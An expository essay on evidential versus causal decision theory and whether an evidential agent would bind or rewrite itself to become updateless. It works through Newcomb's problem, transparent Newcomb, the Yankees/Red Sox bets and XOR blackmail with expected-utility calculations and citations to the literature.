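# Whether evidential decision makers would modify themselves to become updateless

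## Evidential decision theory, policies and updatelessness

Decision theory studies how an agent with uncertain beliefs and settled preferences should choose between acts. Its two best-known rules are evidential decision theory (EDT) and its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT). An agent that follows EDT judges each available act by how good the world is likely to be given that it performs that act, and chooses the best one. An agent that follows CDT instead judges each act by what the act would cause. Philosophers have debated the two for decades and, according to Sjölander (2026) in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, have reached no consensus on which of them captures rational choice.

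A separate question, about EDT alone, is whether an agent that follows EDT and can rewrite its own way of deciding would choose to do so. Several writers have thought that it would make itself "updateless", meaning that it would pick the best overall plan for all the situations it might meet and stick to that plan whatever it learns. Understanding why requires the formulas, two standard cases that pose no problem for EDT, and a careful account of what "becoming updateless" means.

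### The formulas of EDT and CDT

Let P(w | a, x) be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that the actual world is w, given that it performs act a and has observed x. Let U(w) be the utility of that world to the agent. The expected utility of the act under EDT is

EU(a | x) = Σ P(w | a, x) × U(w),

where the sum runs over all the worlds w that the agent considers possible. The agent performs the act for which this number is highest. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state the rule in an equivalent form and add a proviso: the agent leaves out any act to which it already gives probability 0, because conditioning on such an act has no defined result.

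Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, divide the world into factors K that an act cannot influence and factors that it can. An EDT agent weights each possible K by P(K | a), its credence in K given the act, while a CDT agent uses its unconditional credence P(K). The calculations are otherwise the same, so the two rules can disagree only where an act is evidence about something it does not cause. Isaacs and Levinstein criticize EDT but grant that its weighting has a natural motive, because someone who wants to know how much an act will get them cares only about worlds in which they perform it, and P(K | a) is how likely K is in those worlds.

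The formula for EDT goes back to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). EDT became controversial because of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor

An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000; the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who gets such choices right 99% of the time has already filled the opaque box if she expected the agent to take that box alone, and has left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The agent can now "one-box" or "two-box". If dollars stand for utility, EDT gives

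EU(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU(two-box) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and the agent one-boxes. A CDT agent reasons that the money is already in the box or already absent. Whatever credence q it gives to the box being full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so it takes both boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Nozick built the example to set the principle of dominance (never choose an act that does worse however the world happens to be) against a standard principle of expected utility.

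An EDT agent would one-box even if the predictor were much less accurate than 99%. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that with a predictor who is right 75% of the time, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. The agent switches to two-boxing only when the accuracy falls below 50.05%, the threshold that Lewis (1979) gives for these sums of money in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*.

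### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Lewis's "Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem" argues for the claim in its title. One way to predict what an agent will do is to put a replica of it in the same predicament and watch what the replica does. If the replica is the other prisoner, Newcomb's problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares use the following payoffs, which match Lewis's. The table shows the agent's payoffs.

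| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent and its copy sit in separate rooms, and neither choice affects the other. If the copy is exact and both know it, the agent is certain that they will choose alike, so P(copy cooperates | agent cooperates) = 1 and P(copy cooperates | agent defects) = 0. Under EDT, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, so both cooperate and each gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent holds the copy's choice fixed and finds that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does. It defects, as does its copy, and each gets $1,000. Lewis sided with CDT and thought it rational to defect however alike the prisoners are.

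The agent's cooperation depends on its not yet knowing what the copy has done. Once it sees the copy's move, its own choice is no longer evidence about that move.

### Why these two cases create no wish to change

Suppose that on the day before Newcomb's problem, before the predictor has made its prediction, someone offers the agent an unbreakable contract to one-box. An EDT agent expects to one-box anyway, so its expected payoff is $990,000 whether or not it signs, and it would pay nothing for the contract. It would also pay nothing for a contract to cooperate with the copy.

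A CDT agent, by contrast, foresees that it will two-box and that the predictor will very probably predict this, so it expects to get $11,000. Signing a contract before the prediction would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing, so the CDT agent would pay up to $979,000 for it. After the prediction, it would refuse the contract even for free. Newcomb's problem thus gives a CDT agent a strong reason to rewrite itself. Anyone who claims that an EDT agent would do the same needs a different argument.

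*Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if, given an early chance to commit itself, it would in some cases strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. The familiar human example is someone who plans to get up early but then silences the alarm, because a few more minutes in bed become more appealing as the time approaches. An EDT agent's utilities, by contrast, can stay the same throughout. If they do, any difference between its later choices and the ones it now wants must come from what it learns in between.

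### Observations, policies and the updateless formula

An observation is anything the agent learns before it acts, such as the contents of a box or the result of a coin toss. An agent updates when it replaces its credences P(w) with P(w | x) after observing x. From then on, it gives no weight to worlds in which it would have observed something else.

A policy is a function π that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Someone who will hear a weather forecast before leaving home has four policies to choose from: take an umbrella only if the forecast is for rain, take one only if it is not, always take one, never take one. To judge a policy ex ante is to judge it by the credences held before the observation. Its ex ante expected utility is

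EU(π) = Σ P(w | π) × U(w).

Cooper and colleagues define the quantity by conditioning on the policy, and they point out that this is the evidential version. A causal planner can get a different answer. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent will plan to two-box at any later age, while the best policy in the evidential sense is still to one-box.

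The two rules that matter for the rest can now stand next to each other.

**EDT**, having observed x: perform the act a with the highest Σ P(w | a, x) × U(w).

**Updateless EDT**, having observed x: find the policy π with the highest Σ P(w | π) × U(w), and perform π(x).

The EDT agent conditions on an act together with its observation x, whereas the updateless agent conditions on its policy alone. The updateless agent uses x to look up what its policy prescribes, but never to change the weight it gives each world. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the procedure as an algorithm that finishes optimising before any input arrives. As long as it remembers the best mapping from inputs to outputs, it need not calculate an expected utility again.

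Wei Dai (2009) introduced the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post about a program that chooses what to output for a given input. The program compares the consequences of each output across all the worlds it cares about, without an explicit step of Bayesian updating. The name "updateless decision theory" and the choice of whole policies came later. The original version picked an act for each observation separately, and Dai found that an agent's choices could then fail to coordinate. In the LessWrong entry's example, an agent sees a coin toss and then asks for $10 or $20. It receives nothing if a simulation shows that it would have asked for the other sum had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.2 to asking for $20 on the other side of the coin, whatever it does on this one. Then asking for $20 is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 and asking for $10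 is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it asks for $10. An agent comparing policies sees that "$20 on either side" yields $20 for certain.

In most of life updating and planning ahead lead to the same acts. A short piece of algebra explains this. The ex ante value of a policy is a weighted average over observations,

EU(π) = Σ P(x | π) × EU(π | x),

with the sum now running over the observations x. Suppose that the policy is no evidence about which observation the agent will make, so that the weights P(x | π) are the same for every policy. Suppose too that, after each observation, the prospects depend only on the act performed there and not on what the policy would have prescribed elsewhere. The best policy is then simply the one that picks, at every x, the act with the highest EU(a | x), which is the act an EDT agent would choose on the spot. The umbrella case meets both conditions, because forecasters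 do not respond to one person's habits. In the standard Newcomb problem the agent learns nothing that depends on its policy or on the prediction, so choosing a policy comes to the same thing as choosing an act.

The agreement can fail when an agent's observation depends on a prediction of how it would react to that observation, or when its payoff depends on what it would have done after a different observation. In some of these problems, even an EDT agent does better by committing in advance.

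### Binding, self-modification and acting as if bound

"Becoming updateless" can mean several things, and arguments about EDT often slide from one to another.

Binding means irrevocably fixing one's later acts. An agent can do this for a single problem by signing a contract, or by handing its money to someone who will release it only on certain terms. This does not change the agent's decision rule, so an EDT agent that binds itself in this way still chooses as EDT agents do once the problem is over.

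An agent that self-modifies binds itself by replacing its decision rule. This binds it more broadly than a contract would, because the new rule governs every later choice, including choices in problems the agent never foresaw. Writers on LessWrong call the new rule the "son" of the old one. Son-of-CDT is the rule that a CDT agent would choose to replace CDT with, and son-of-EDT is the rule that an EDT agent would choose to replace EDT with. Son-of-EDT might be updateless EDT, a rule that only partly resembles it, or EDT again.

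An agent might also follow an updateless rule without ever having bound itself to do so. One theory of this kind is Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory. As Isaacs and Levinstein roughly describe it, an agent does whatever it would have wanted, at the beginning of its life, to bind itself to do. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a similar attitude. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. That inference is open to dispute, and they report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept temporal inconsistency as rational.

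Signing a contract and rewriting one's decision rule are both acts, so an EDT agent can use EU(a | x) to compare either of them with its other options. An agent that has already observed x, with no contract or new rule in force, compares its acts using P(w | a, x). This calculation doesn't include whether the agent would have gladly signed a contract the day before, so that fact gives it no reason to behave as if bound.

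### The question and two answers

Suppose that an EDT agent finds it best to replace itself with a rule that follows the best policy. This leaves open which credences determine the best policy, since the agent has already learned a good deal by the time it modifies itself.

One answer is that the pressure to modify itself makes the agent fully updateless, so it follows the policy that is best by a prior that excludes even what it knew when it first deliberated. The other answer is that the agent becomes updateless only from the time of modification. It then follows the policy that was best by its credences at that moment, which reflect everything it had learned by then.

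Suppose an agent sees a coin land heads on Sunday, rewrites itself on Monday and sees a second coin land on Tuesday. Whether it becomes fully updateless or updateless only from Monday, its plan covers both ways the Tuesday coin might fall, and it gives weight to both even after seeing the result. The difference is in how it treats the Sunday coin. A fully updateless agent still gives weight to the worlds in which that coin landed tails, and on Wednesday it will make sacrifices for the sake of what happens in them. An agent that is updateless only from Monday treats heads as settled. The difference is greatest for an agent that first faces a problem after the decisive observation has been made, with no earlier chance to bind itself.

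## Transparent Newcomb: why an evidential agent would bind itself before looking

Making both boxes in Newcomb's problem transparent gives an EDT agent a reason to bind itself, because the agent will see whether the million is there before it chooses. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of CDT, devised this version, now called transparent Newcomb. Meacham (2009) uses it in *Binding and Its Consequences* to work out how much being able to bind oneself helps evidential and causal agents.

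The exact rule for filling the box matters here, because the agent's choice can now depend on what it sees. In Meacham's version, the predictor predicts either one-boxing or two-boxing. Either prediction would come true for an agent that would take one box if it saw the million and both if it didn't. Meacham assumes that the predictor leaves the box empty for such an agent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids this difficulty with a predictor who puts the million in the box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take one box if it saw the box full. The figures below use this rule and a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

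### What the agent does once it has looked

Suppose that the agent sees the million. Its credence that the box is full is now 1, and it stays 1 whichever act the agent conditions on. If it sees an empty box, its credence that the box is full is 0 on either act. The expected utilities are therefore

EU(one-box | full) = 1,000,000 and EU(two-box | full) = 1,001,000

EU(one-box | empty) = 0 and EU(two-box | empty) = 1,000

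and the agent takes both boxes in either case. In the original problem it took one box because doing so was strong evidence that the million was there. Now it already knows, and its act can tell it nothing more.

MacDermott and colleagues make the same point with a causal graph. The agent's policy influences both its act and the prediction, so the act normally carries information about the prediction and hence about the money. Conditioning on the contents of the box fixes the prediction and blocks the path from act to prediction. Only the direct effect of the extra $1,000 remains, and EDT and CDT agree about that effect.

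### The value of binding

Before it looks, the agent can compare the four policies open to it.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Ex ante expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,010 |

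An EDT agent that has not bound itself knows it will take both boxes whatever it sees, so it expects $11,000. If it could bind itself to take one box when the million is there, it would expect $990,010 minus the price of binding, so it would pay anything below $979,010. At a price close to that limit, it would usually end up with about $21,000, but one time in a hundred it would find an empty box and lose about $978,000.

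When the two boxes visibly hold $1,001,000, taking only one costs the agent $1,000, and an agent that has updated on seeing the money counts only that cost. Before looking, an agent willing to bear the cost has a 99% chance of finding the million, compared with 1% for an agent that isn't. In the algebra for policies, the weights P(x | π) now depend on the policy, so the best policy can differ from the one that picks the best act after each observation.

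### Binding after the prediction

As in the ordinary Newcomb problem, a CDT agent would pay to bind itself only before the prediction. Meacham considers a predictor who made her prediction before the agent was born. Suppose a CDT agent in this position has not looked and gives credence q to the box being full. If it binds itself to take one box when the box is full, it expects 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q). If it stays free, it expects 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Binding costs it 1,000q on average, so it refuses even a free contract.

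The EDT agent evaluates the contract by conditioning on signing it. If it signs, the predictor very probably foresaw that it would take one box and so put the million there. The date of the prediction does not affect this calculation.

| When the offer comes | Most an EDT agent would pay | Most a CDT agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $979,010 | $979,010 |
| After the prediction, before looking | $979,010 | Nothing; it refuses a free contract |
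| After looking | Nothing | Nothing |

The middle row holds only if the predictor's 99% accuracy extends to agents that bind themselves, so that signing is good evidence about what she predicted, and only if the agent has not learned about the prediction in some other way. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells imagines a predictor who fills the box for anyone whose brain scan shows a certain property. He compares her with an observer who fills the box for anyone with blue eyes. People who know their own eye colour learn nothing about the box from their own choice, even if blue-eyed people tend to choose differently from others. By the same reasoning, an agent that already knew the result of its own brain scan would find no good news in signing the contract. "Before looking" therefore has to mean before learning anything that settles what the predictor expected.

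### Binding with a deposit

The agent can get the million without rewriting its decision rule. Suppose it can place $1,001 in escrow before it looks, with someone who will return the money only if it takes one box. Taking the second box would then gain $1,000 but forfeit $1,001, so an ordinary EDT agent will take one box whatever it sees.

One can easily model this choice so that an EDT agent has no reason to make the deposit. With a perfect predictor, the possible results seem to be these.

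| First step | Later choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Escrow | Both boxes | −$1 |
| No escrow | One box | $1,000,000 |
| No escrow | Both boxes | $1,000 |

An EDT agent that has made no deposit will take both boxes once it has looked, so it cannot count on getting the $1,000,000 in the third row. Decision theorists call an agent myopic if it ignores such facts about its later choices, and sophisticated if it predicts those choices and picks its first step accordingly. A myopic EDT agent sees the same best result with or without the deposit, so the deposit appears pointless to it and even the smallest fee would deter it. A sophisticated EDT agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and makes the deposit.

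Even a sophisticated model can go wrong if it works backwards from the last step and keeps the contents of the box fixed throughout. Whatever the box holds, an agent that has made the deposit leaves $1,000 behind, so the deposit looks like a $1,000 loss. A CDT agent does keep the contents fixed at the first step, but an EDT agent has not yet looked, so it weights them by P(full | escrow) and P(full | no escrow). With the 99% predictor, it values the deposit at $990,000 and going without at $11,000. EDT therefore favours the deposit as long as the model lets the agent predict its own later choice and treat the deposit as evidence about the box. An agent that could resolve to take one box and keep to it would need no deposit, but it would no longer be following EDT at the moment of choice.

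A deposit covers a single problem that the agent knows is coming. Whether an agent should bind itself against problems it may never meet is less clear. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a demon who puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Someone committed to one-boxing in the ordinary problem would get $1,000 from this demon, and a committed two-boxer would get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this demon is any more far-fetched than the usual predictor. So the $979,010 is what binding is worth to an agent that expects transparent Newcomb in particular.

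### Paying not to look

If no contract is available, the agent can get almost the same benefit by staying ignorant. In a case that Isaacs and Levinstein call Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor reliably predicts both whether the agent will pay and how many boxes it will then take. She fills the opaque box if she expects the agent to take only one box.

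An EDT agent knows that it will take both boxes if it learns the contents. If it does not learn them, it faces the ordinary Newcomb problem and takes one box. With a 99% predictor, paying $1 not to learn the contents is worth $990,000 − $1 = $989,999 and refusing to pay is worth $11,000, so the agent pays. It would pay up to $979,000. Wells calculates a limit of $799,000 for his own version, which has a 90% predictor. Ignorance is worth $10 less than the best contract, because an agent that cannot see that a box is empty cannot take the extra $1,000 when the predictor has made a mistake.

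Isaacs and Levinstein do not regard this case as the best evidence against EDT. The agent would rather bind itself for free and look. It pays the dollar only because it lacks that option, and paying leads to a better choice later. They contrast this with Torture, their case in which a captive sees a red light that is a 90% reliable sign that he will be tortured. He can pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory. If he has paid, a red light is weaker evidence that he will be tortured, so an EDT agent pays. No later choice depends on that evidence, so they find this payment much harder to defend.

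### Why free information can have negative value

It is odd to pay for ignorance, because in ordinary problems free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation. The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect in 1967. An agent that will observe x before acting can choose the best act for each x separately, and on average this is at least as good as choosing one act for every x:

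Σ P(x) × max EU(a | x) ≥ max Σ P(x) × EU(a | x),

where each maximum is over acts. The right-hand side is the value of acting without the information, provided that the probabilities P(x) are the same whichever act the agent performs.

An EDT agent in Newcomb's problem assigns a different probability to the box being full depending on whether it looks first. It values one-boxing without looking at Σ P(x | one-box) × EU(one-box | x), where x is whether the box is full or empty, and this gives the full box a weight of 0.99. If the agent looks, it will take both boxes, so the full box has a weight of only 0.01. Looking lets it collect an extra $1,000 in either case, but the predictor has probably left the box empty for an agent that looks. The agent expects $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it one-boxes without looking, so the value of looking is 11,000 − 990,000 = −$979,000.

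Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, treats this reversal as a defect in EDT. He proposes that acquiring evidence should never change an agent's preferences in a way the agent could foresee. More exactly, an act's desirability now should equal its expected desirability after the evidence comes in. CDT agents meet this condition in Newcomb's problem because their present unconditional credence that the box is full equals the average of the credences they expect to have later. This equality can fail for the conditional credences that EDT uses.

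To support the condition, Arntzenius imagines a friend who shares the agent's values and initial beliefs but has learned more. He argues that the agent should take the friend's advice, and should trust its better-informed later self in the same way. This analogy assumes that following the advice is not itself evidence of a bad outcome. In transparent Newcomb, the friend would recommend taking both boxes whatever he had seen, so the agent can predict the advice. Under EDT, being the sort of agent that follows it counts as strong evidence that the box is empty.

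### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius also gives a case in which information harms an EDT agent even though no one has filled boxes in advance. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, and before each game the agent must make one of two bets.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet on the Yankees** | +$1 | −$2 |
| **Bet on the Red Sox** | −$1 | +$2 |

With no other information, a bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 and a bet on the Red Sox −$0.70. But just before each bet, a perfect predictor of both the game and the agent's choice announces whether the agent will win its bet. If the agent hears that it will win, a Red Sox bet pays $2 and a Yankees bet $1. If it hears that it will lose, a Red Sox bet loses $1 and a Yankees bet $2. An EDT agent therefore bets on the Red Sox either way. Over ten games it can expect to win once and lose nine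 times, a net loss of $7. A bettor who ignored the announcements and always backed the Yankees could expect to gain $7.

Looking inside the box removes a connection between the agent's act and the money, whereas the announcement creates one between the agent's bet and the result of the game. Before the announcement, the bet tells the agent nothing about who will win. Once it hears "you will win", a bet on the Red Sox implies a Red Sox victory, so the agent bets as though it could pick the winning team. Meacham points out that an EDT agent able to bind itself would commit to the Yankees before the first announcement. Given the figures above, it would pay up to $14 to do so for ten games. In a variant that Wells describes, the agent pays to silence the predictor instead.

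Arntzenius credits the $7 profit to CDT, but he adds in a note that his causal bettor has no beliefs about which bet it will make. That matters because Wells shows that a CDT agent that knows how it reasons cannot expect to always bet on the Yankees. If it hears that it will lose and is confident that it will bet on the Yankees, it must also be confident that the Yankees will lose, which makes the other bet look better. Like the EDT agent, it would pay to avoid hearing the prediction, and it would end up no richer.

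### "Why ain'cha rich?" as an argument against EDT

Defenders of EDT have long argued that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers leave Newcomb's problem richer than two-boxers. Gibbard and Harper meant transparent Newcomb as a reply. People who take one box even when they can see into both tend to get the million, while EDT agents, like CDT agents, get $1,000. If wealth showed which rule was rational, it would count against EDT too. Arntzenius uses a betting case for the same purpose.

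Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, defend EDT by arguing that the betting example is subtly incoherent and that it averages the agent's returns over the wrong set of acts. Wells explains why the set matters. Bettors who have heard that they will win make $2 by backing the Red Sox and $1 by backing the Yankees. Among those who have heard that they will lose, Red Sox backers lose $1 and Yankees backers lose $2. So when an EDT agent backs the Red Sox, it does not expect to do worse by it. Before the announcement it would expect to do worse, but EDT does not then recommend backing the Red Sox. The case seems to show an EDT agent choosing a foreseeably worse bet only if one combines the agent's choice after the announcement with its forecast from before it.

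Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) extends this defence to transparent Newcomb. According to the blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, Ahmed holds that what is foreseeable depends on the agent's evidence when it chooses, so someone looking at an empty box cannot foresee a million from any choice. The post objects that judging choices by their expected return on the evidence at the time of choice is EDT, so the defence assumes what it needs to prove. It admits that the causal way of comparing agents, which holds fixed everything outside their control, is no more neutral.

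Wells tries to construct a case without this weakness. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. On average, taking it for free gains the agent $1,000 and buying it loses $2,000. A predictor has set a light according to the contents and her prediction of whether the agent will buy. If the box holds a cheque and she expects the agent to take the box for free, the light is on. If it holds a bill and she expects the agent to buy, the light is off. Otherwise she tosses a coin to set the light.

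If the predictor is perfect and the light is on, an agent that buys the box is certain to get a cheque and gain $3,000 net, while one that takes it for free has a two-thirds chance of a cheque and expects about $2,667. If the light is off, buying has an expected value of about −$3,667 and not buying −$4,000. An EDT agent that sees the light therefore buys the box whether the light is on or off. Because it knows this in advance, it pays Wells's fee of $2,000 not to see the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and makes $1,000 on average. The CDT agent doesn't do better because the predictor gave it a better box, since a coin settled the contents.

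Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reports Ahmed's answer to Wells, which is that the two agents are not in the same position at the first step because each knows which rule it will follow at the second. Weatherson replies that one-boxers and two-boxers in the ordinary Newcomb problem also have different beliefs about what they face, so Ahmed's answer would equally defeat the original argument for EDT. He adds a signalling game in which an EDT agent averages 42 units of utility and a follower of one version of CDT averages 127. Lowering a single payoff from 400 to below 60 would put the EDT agent ahead without changing either agent's choices. He concludes that supporters of EDT cannot coherently use the argument from wealth.

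Ahmed and Price's defence concerns whether the later choice is rational given what the agent then knows. Even an EDT agent that fully accepts this defence will, before the announcement, prefer to be an agent that backs the Yankees, so it will still want to bind itself.

Meacham describes the underlying problem as a failure of self-recommendation. A decision rule is self-recommending if it ranks its own pattern of choices among the best patterns to have. EDT isn't self-recommending in transparent Newcomb, because it ranks taking one box whatever one sees above its own pattern. A rule can also fail this test for reasons that don't count against it, such as when the agent expects to forget something, acquire different values or give in to temptation. Meacham therefore considers only agents that expect to update correctly, keep their values and follow the rule. EDT still fails the test for these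 agents, unless they can bind themselves before they look.

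## XOR blackmail: paying for good news, and committing not to

An EDT agent that cannot bind itself misses out on money in transparent Newcomb, and in XOR blackmail it pays and gets nothing in return. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true.

In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. It does not know whether the rumour is true. A predictor who is greedy but strictly honest finds out, and also predicts whether the agent would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter if and only if exactly one of the following holds:

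- the house has no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites, and the agent will refuse.

In the letter she explains this rule and asks for the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares assume for simplicity that she never makes a mistake. She did not bring the termites and will not remove them, so paying does not affect the house.

### With the letter in hand

Once the agent has read the letter, it knows that one of the two conditions holds. If it pays, it must be the first, and the house has no termites. If it refuses, it must be the second. So

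P(termites | pay, letter) = 0 and P(termites | refuse, letter) = 1

EU(pay | letter) = −1,000 and EU(refuse | letter) = −1,000,000

and the agent pays. How likely it thought termites were before the letter came makes no difference. Nor does the size of the demand, as long as it is below $1,000,000. A CDT agent with any credence t in termites values paying at −1,000,000t − 1,000 and refusing at −1,000,000t, so it refuses.

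EDT still recommends paying if the predictor sometimes errs. Suppose she is right 99% of the time, whether the agent pays or refuses, and the agent initially gave termites a probability of 1%. An agent that refuses might have received the letter because it has termites and she predicted correctly (0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099), or because it has none and she wrongly expected it to pay (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). These are equally likely, so an agent that refuses has a 50% chance of termites and an expected loss of $500,000. An agent that pays has about a 0.01% chance of termites and an expected loss of about $1,102, including the payment. With the other figures unchanged, an EDT agent pays whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 51.3%.

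### What a policy of paying costs

Before any letter arrives, the agent can compare a policy of paying with a policy of refusing. Let p be the agent's credence that the house has termites, and assume again that the predictor is perfect.

| | Termites (probability p) | No termites (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy of paying** | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| **Policy of refusing** | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

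The ex ante expected utilities are

EU(policy of paying) = −1,000,000p − 1,000(1 − p)

EU(policy of refusing) = −1,000,000p

so paying costs (1 − p) × $1,000 more than refusing. If p = 0.01, a payer expects to lose $10,990 and a refuser $10,000, a difference of $990.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 such houses have termites. If all the owners are payers, the predictor sends 9,900 letters and collects $9.9 million. If they are all refusers, she sends 100 letters and collects nothing. Either way, 100 houses have termites. Soares and Levinstein (2017) make the same point in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, arguing that a readiness to pay changes only the circumstances in which the predictor sends the letter and doesn't really improve the agent's situation.

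Paying looks so attractive to an owner holding the letter because the predictor writes only to payers whose houses are sound and refusers whose houses have termites. Among all owners, payers and refusers are equally likely to have termites.

If no letter comes, a payer that knows of the scheme learns that it has termites. With p = 0.01, its credence in termites has a 99% chance of falling to 0 and a 1% chance of rising to 1. A refuser's credence rises to 1 if the letter comes and falls to 0 if it doesn't. Either way, the agent's expected credence is the 1% it started with. A payer therefore spends $1,000 on good news that it can get only by having a policy that makes the absence of a letter bad news.

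In the algebra for policies, the weights P(x | π) again depend on the policy, since a payer receives the letter with probability 0.99 and a refuser with probability 0.01. An agent that compares acts after reading the letter ignores this difference, so paying looks $999,000 better to it even though the policy of paying is $990 worse.

### When the agent would bind itself

Suppose that, before an EDT agent knows whether a letter is coming, someone offers it an unbreakable contract to refuse to pay. Signing is no evidence about termites, so the agent expects to lose $10,000 if it signs and $10,990 if it doesn't. It would therefore pay up to $990 for the contract. As in transparent Newcomb, this holds even if the predictor has already made her prediction and posted the letter, provided that she foresees contracts as well as choices. A CDT agent would pay nothing for the contract, because it is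 going to refuse anyway.

Now suppose that the offer comes after the agent has read the letter. Signing guarantees that it will refuse, and given the letter, refusal implies termites:

EU(sign | letter) = −1,000,000 and EU(stay free and pay | letter) = −1,000.

The contract that was worth $990 in the morning now looks like a loss of $999,000, so the agent would reject it even if it were free. Rewriting its decision rule so that it refuses this letter would be no more attractive, because any guarantee of refusal is equally bad news. The agent could still pay this time and bind itself to refuse later letters about other rumours, whose contents it has not yet learned.

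The agent therefore wants to bind itself only until it learns that the letter has been sent to it. If a neighbour reliably reports that the predictor has posted the letter, the agent has the same evidence as if it had opened the envelope, and will reject the contract.

An agent that expects the scheme can also protect itself by making sure it never gets this evidence. *Exploiting EDT*, a forum post by Benya_Fallenstein (2014), describes an earlier version of the case, in which the demand comes by email. A commenter, abramdemski, points out that an EDT agent aware of the plan would send such emails to its spam folder and block the sender's calls. An agent that doesn't read the demand won't pay it, so the filter saves the same $990 as the contract.

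The contract has one advantage over the filter. LessWrong's entry *termite dilemma* notes that people who predictably refuse to pay get a valuable warning of termites for free when they receive the letter. An owner who could limit the damage by acting early would do better to sign the contract and read the mail.

The $990 figure also depends on the agent being sure that the predictor will run her scheme. If the agent thinks the chance is only one in a thousand, a contract covering this scheme alone is worth 99 cents. The contract is also worth less when termites are more likely. At p = 0.5, it is worth $500 to an agent who is sure of the scheme, because a payer has only an even chance of receiving a demand.

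### How the case differs from transparent Newcomb

The timing of the wish to bind is the same in both problems, but the unbound agent goes wrong in different ways.

| | Transparent Newcomb | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| **EDT agent's act after observing** | Takes both boxes | Pays $1,000 |
| **CDT agent's act after observing** | Takes both boxes | Refuses |
| **Value of binding to an EDT agent before observing** | $979,010 | $990 |
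| **Value of binding to it after observing** | −$1,000 (full box) | −$999,000 |

In transparent Newcomb, the agent's policy is evidence about whether the million is there, so an unbound agent misses out on a gain it would probably have had if it were bound.

In XOR blackmail, the agent's policy is not evidence about whether the house has termites. The letter creates an evidential connection between the act and the termites, much as the announcement did in Arntzenius's baseball bets. The unbound agent then pays $1,000 because of that connection, even though paying does not affect whether the house has termites.

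The two problems therefore support different objections to EDT. An agent that stopped treating its acts as evidence for things they don't cause would no longer pay the predictor in XOR blackmail, but it would still take both boxes in transparent Newcomb. Using EDT to choose a policy before seeing the letter or the boxes' contents gives the better result in both problems.

### From a stock-market scandal to termites

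Fallenstein's post responded to an older objection to EDT, the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to imply that the agent should give up smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. The usual reply is the "tickle defence", which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Ellery Eells. An agent that notices its desire to smoke already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking provides no more. Fallenstein thought this reply would work for an AI system, which would know its own utility function, and wanted a case in which self-knowledge would not help.

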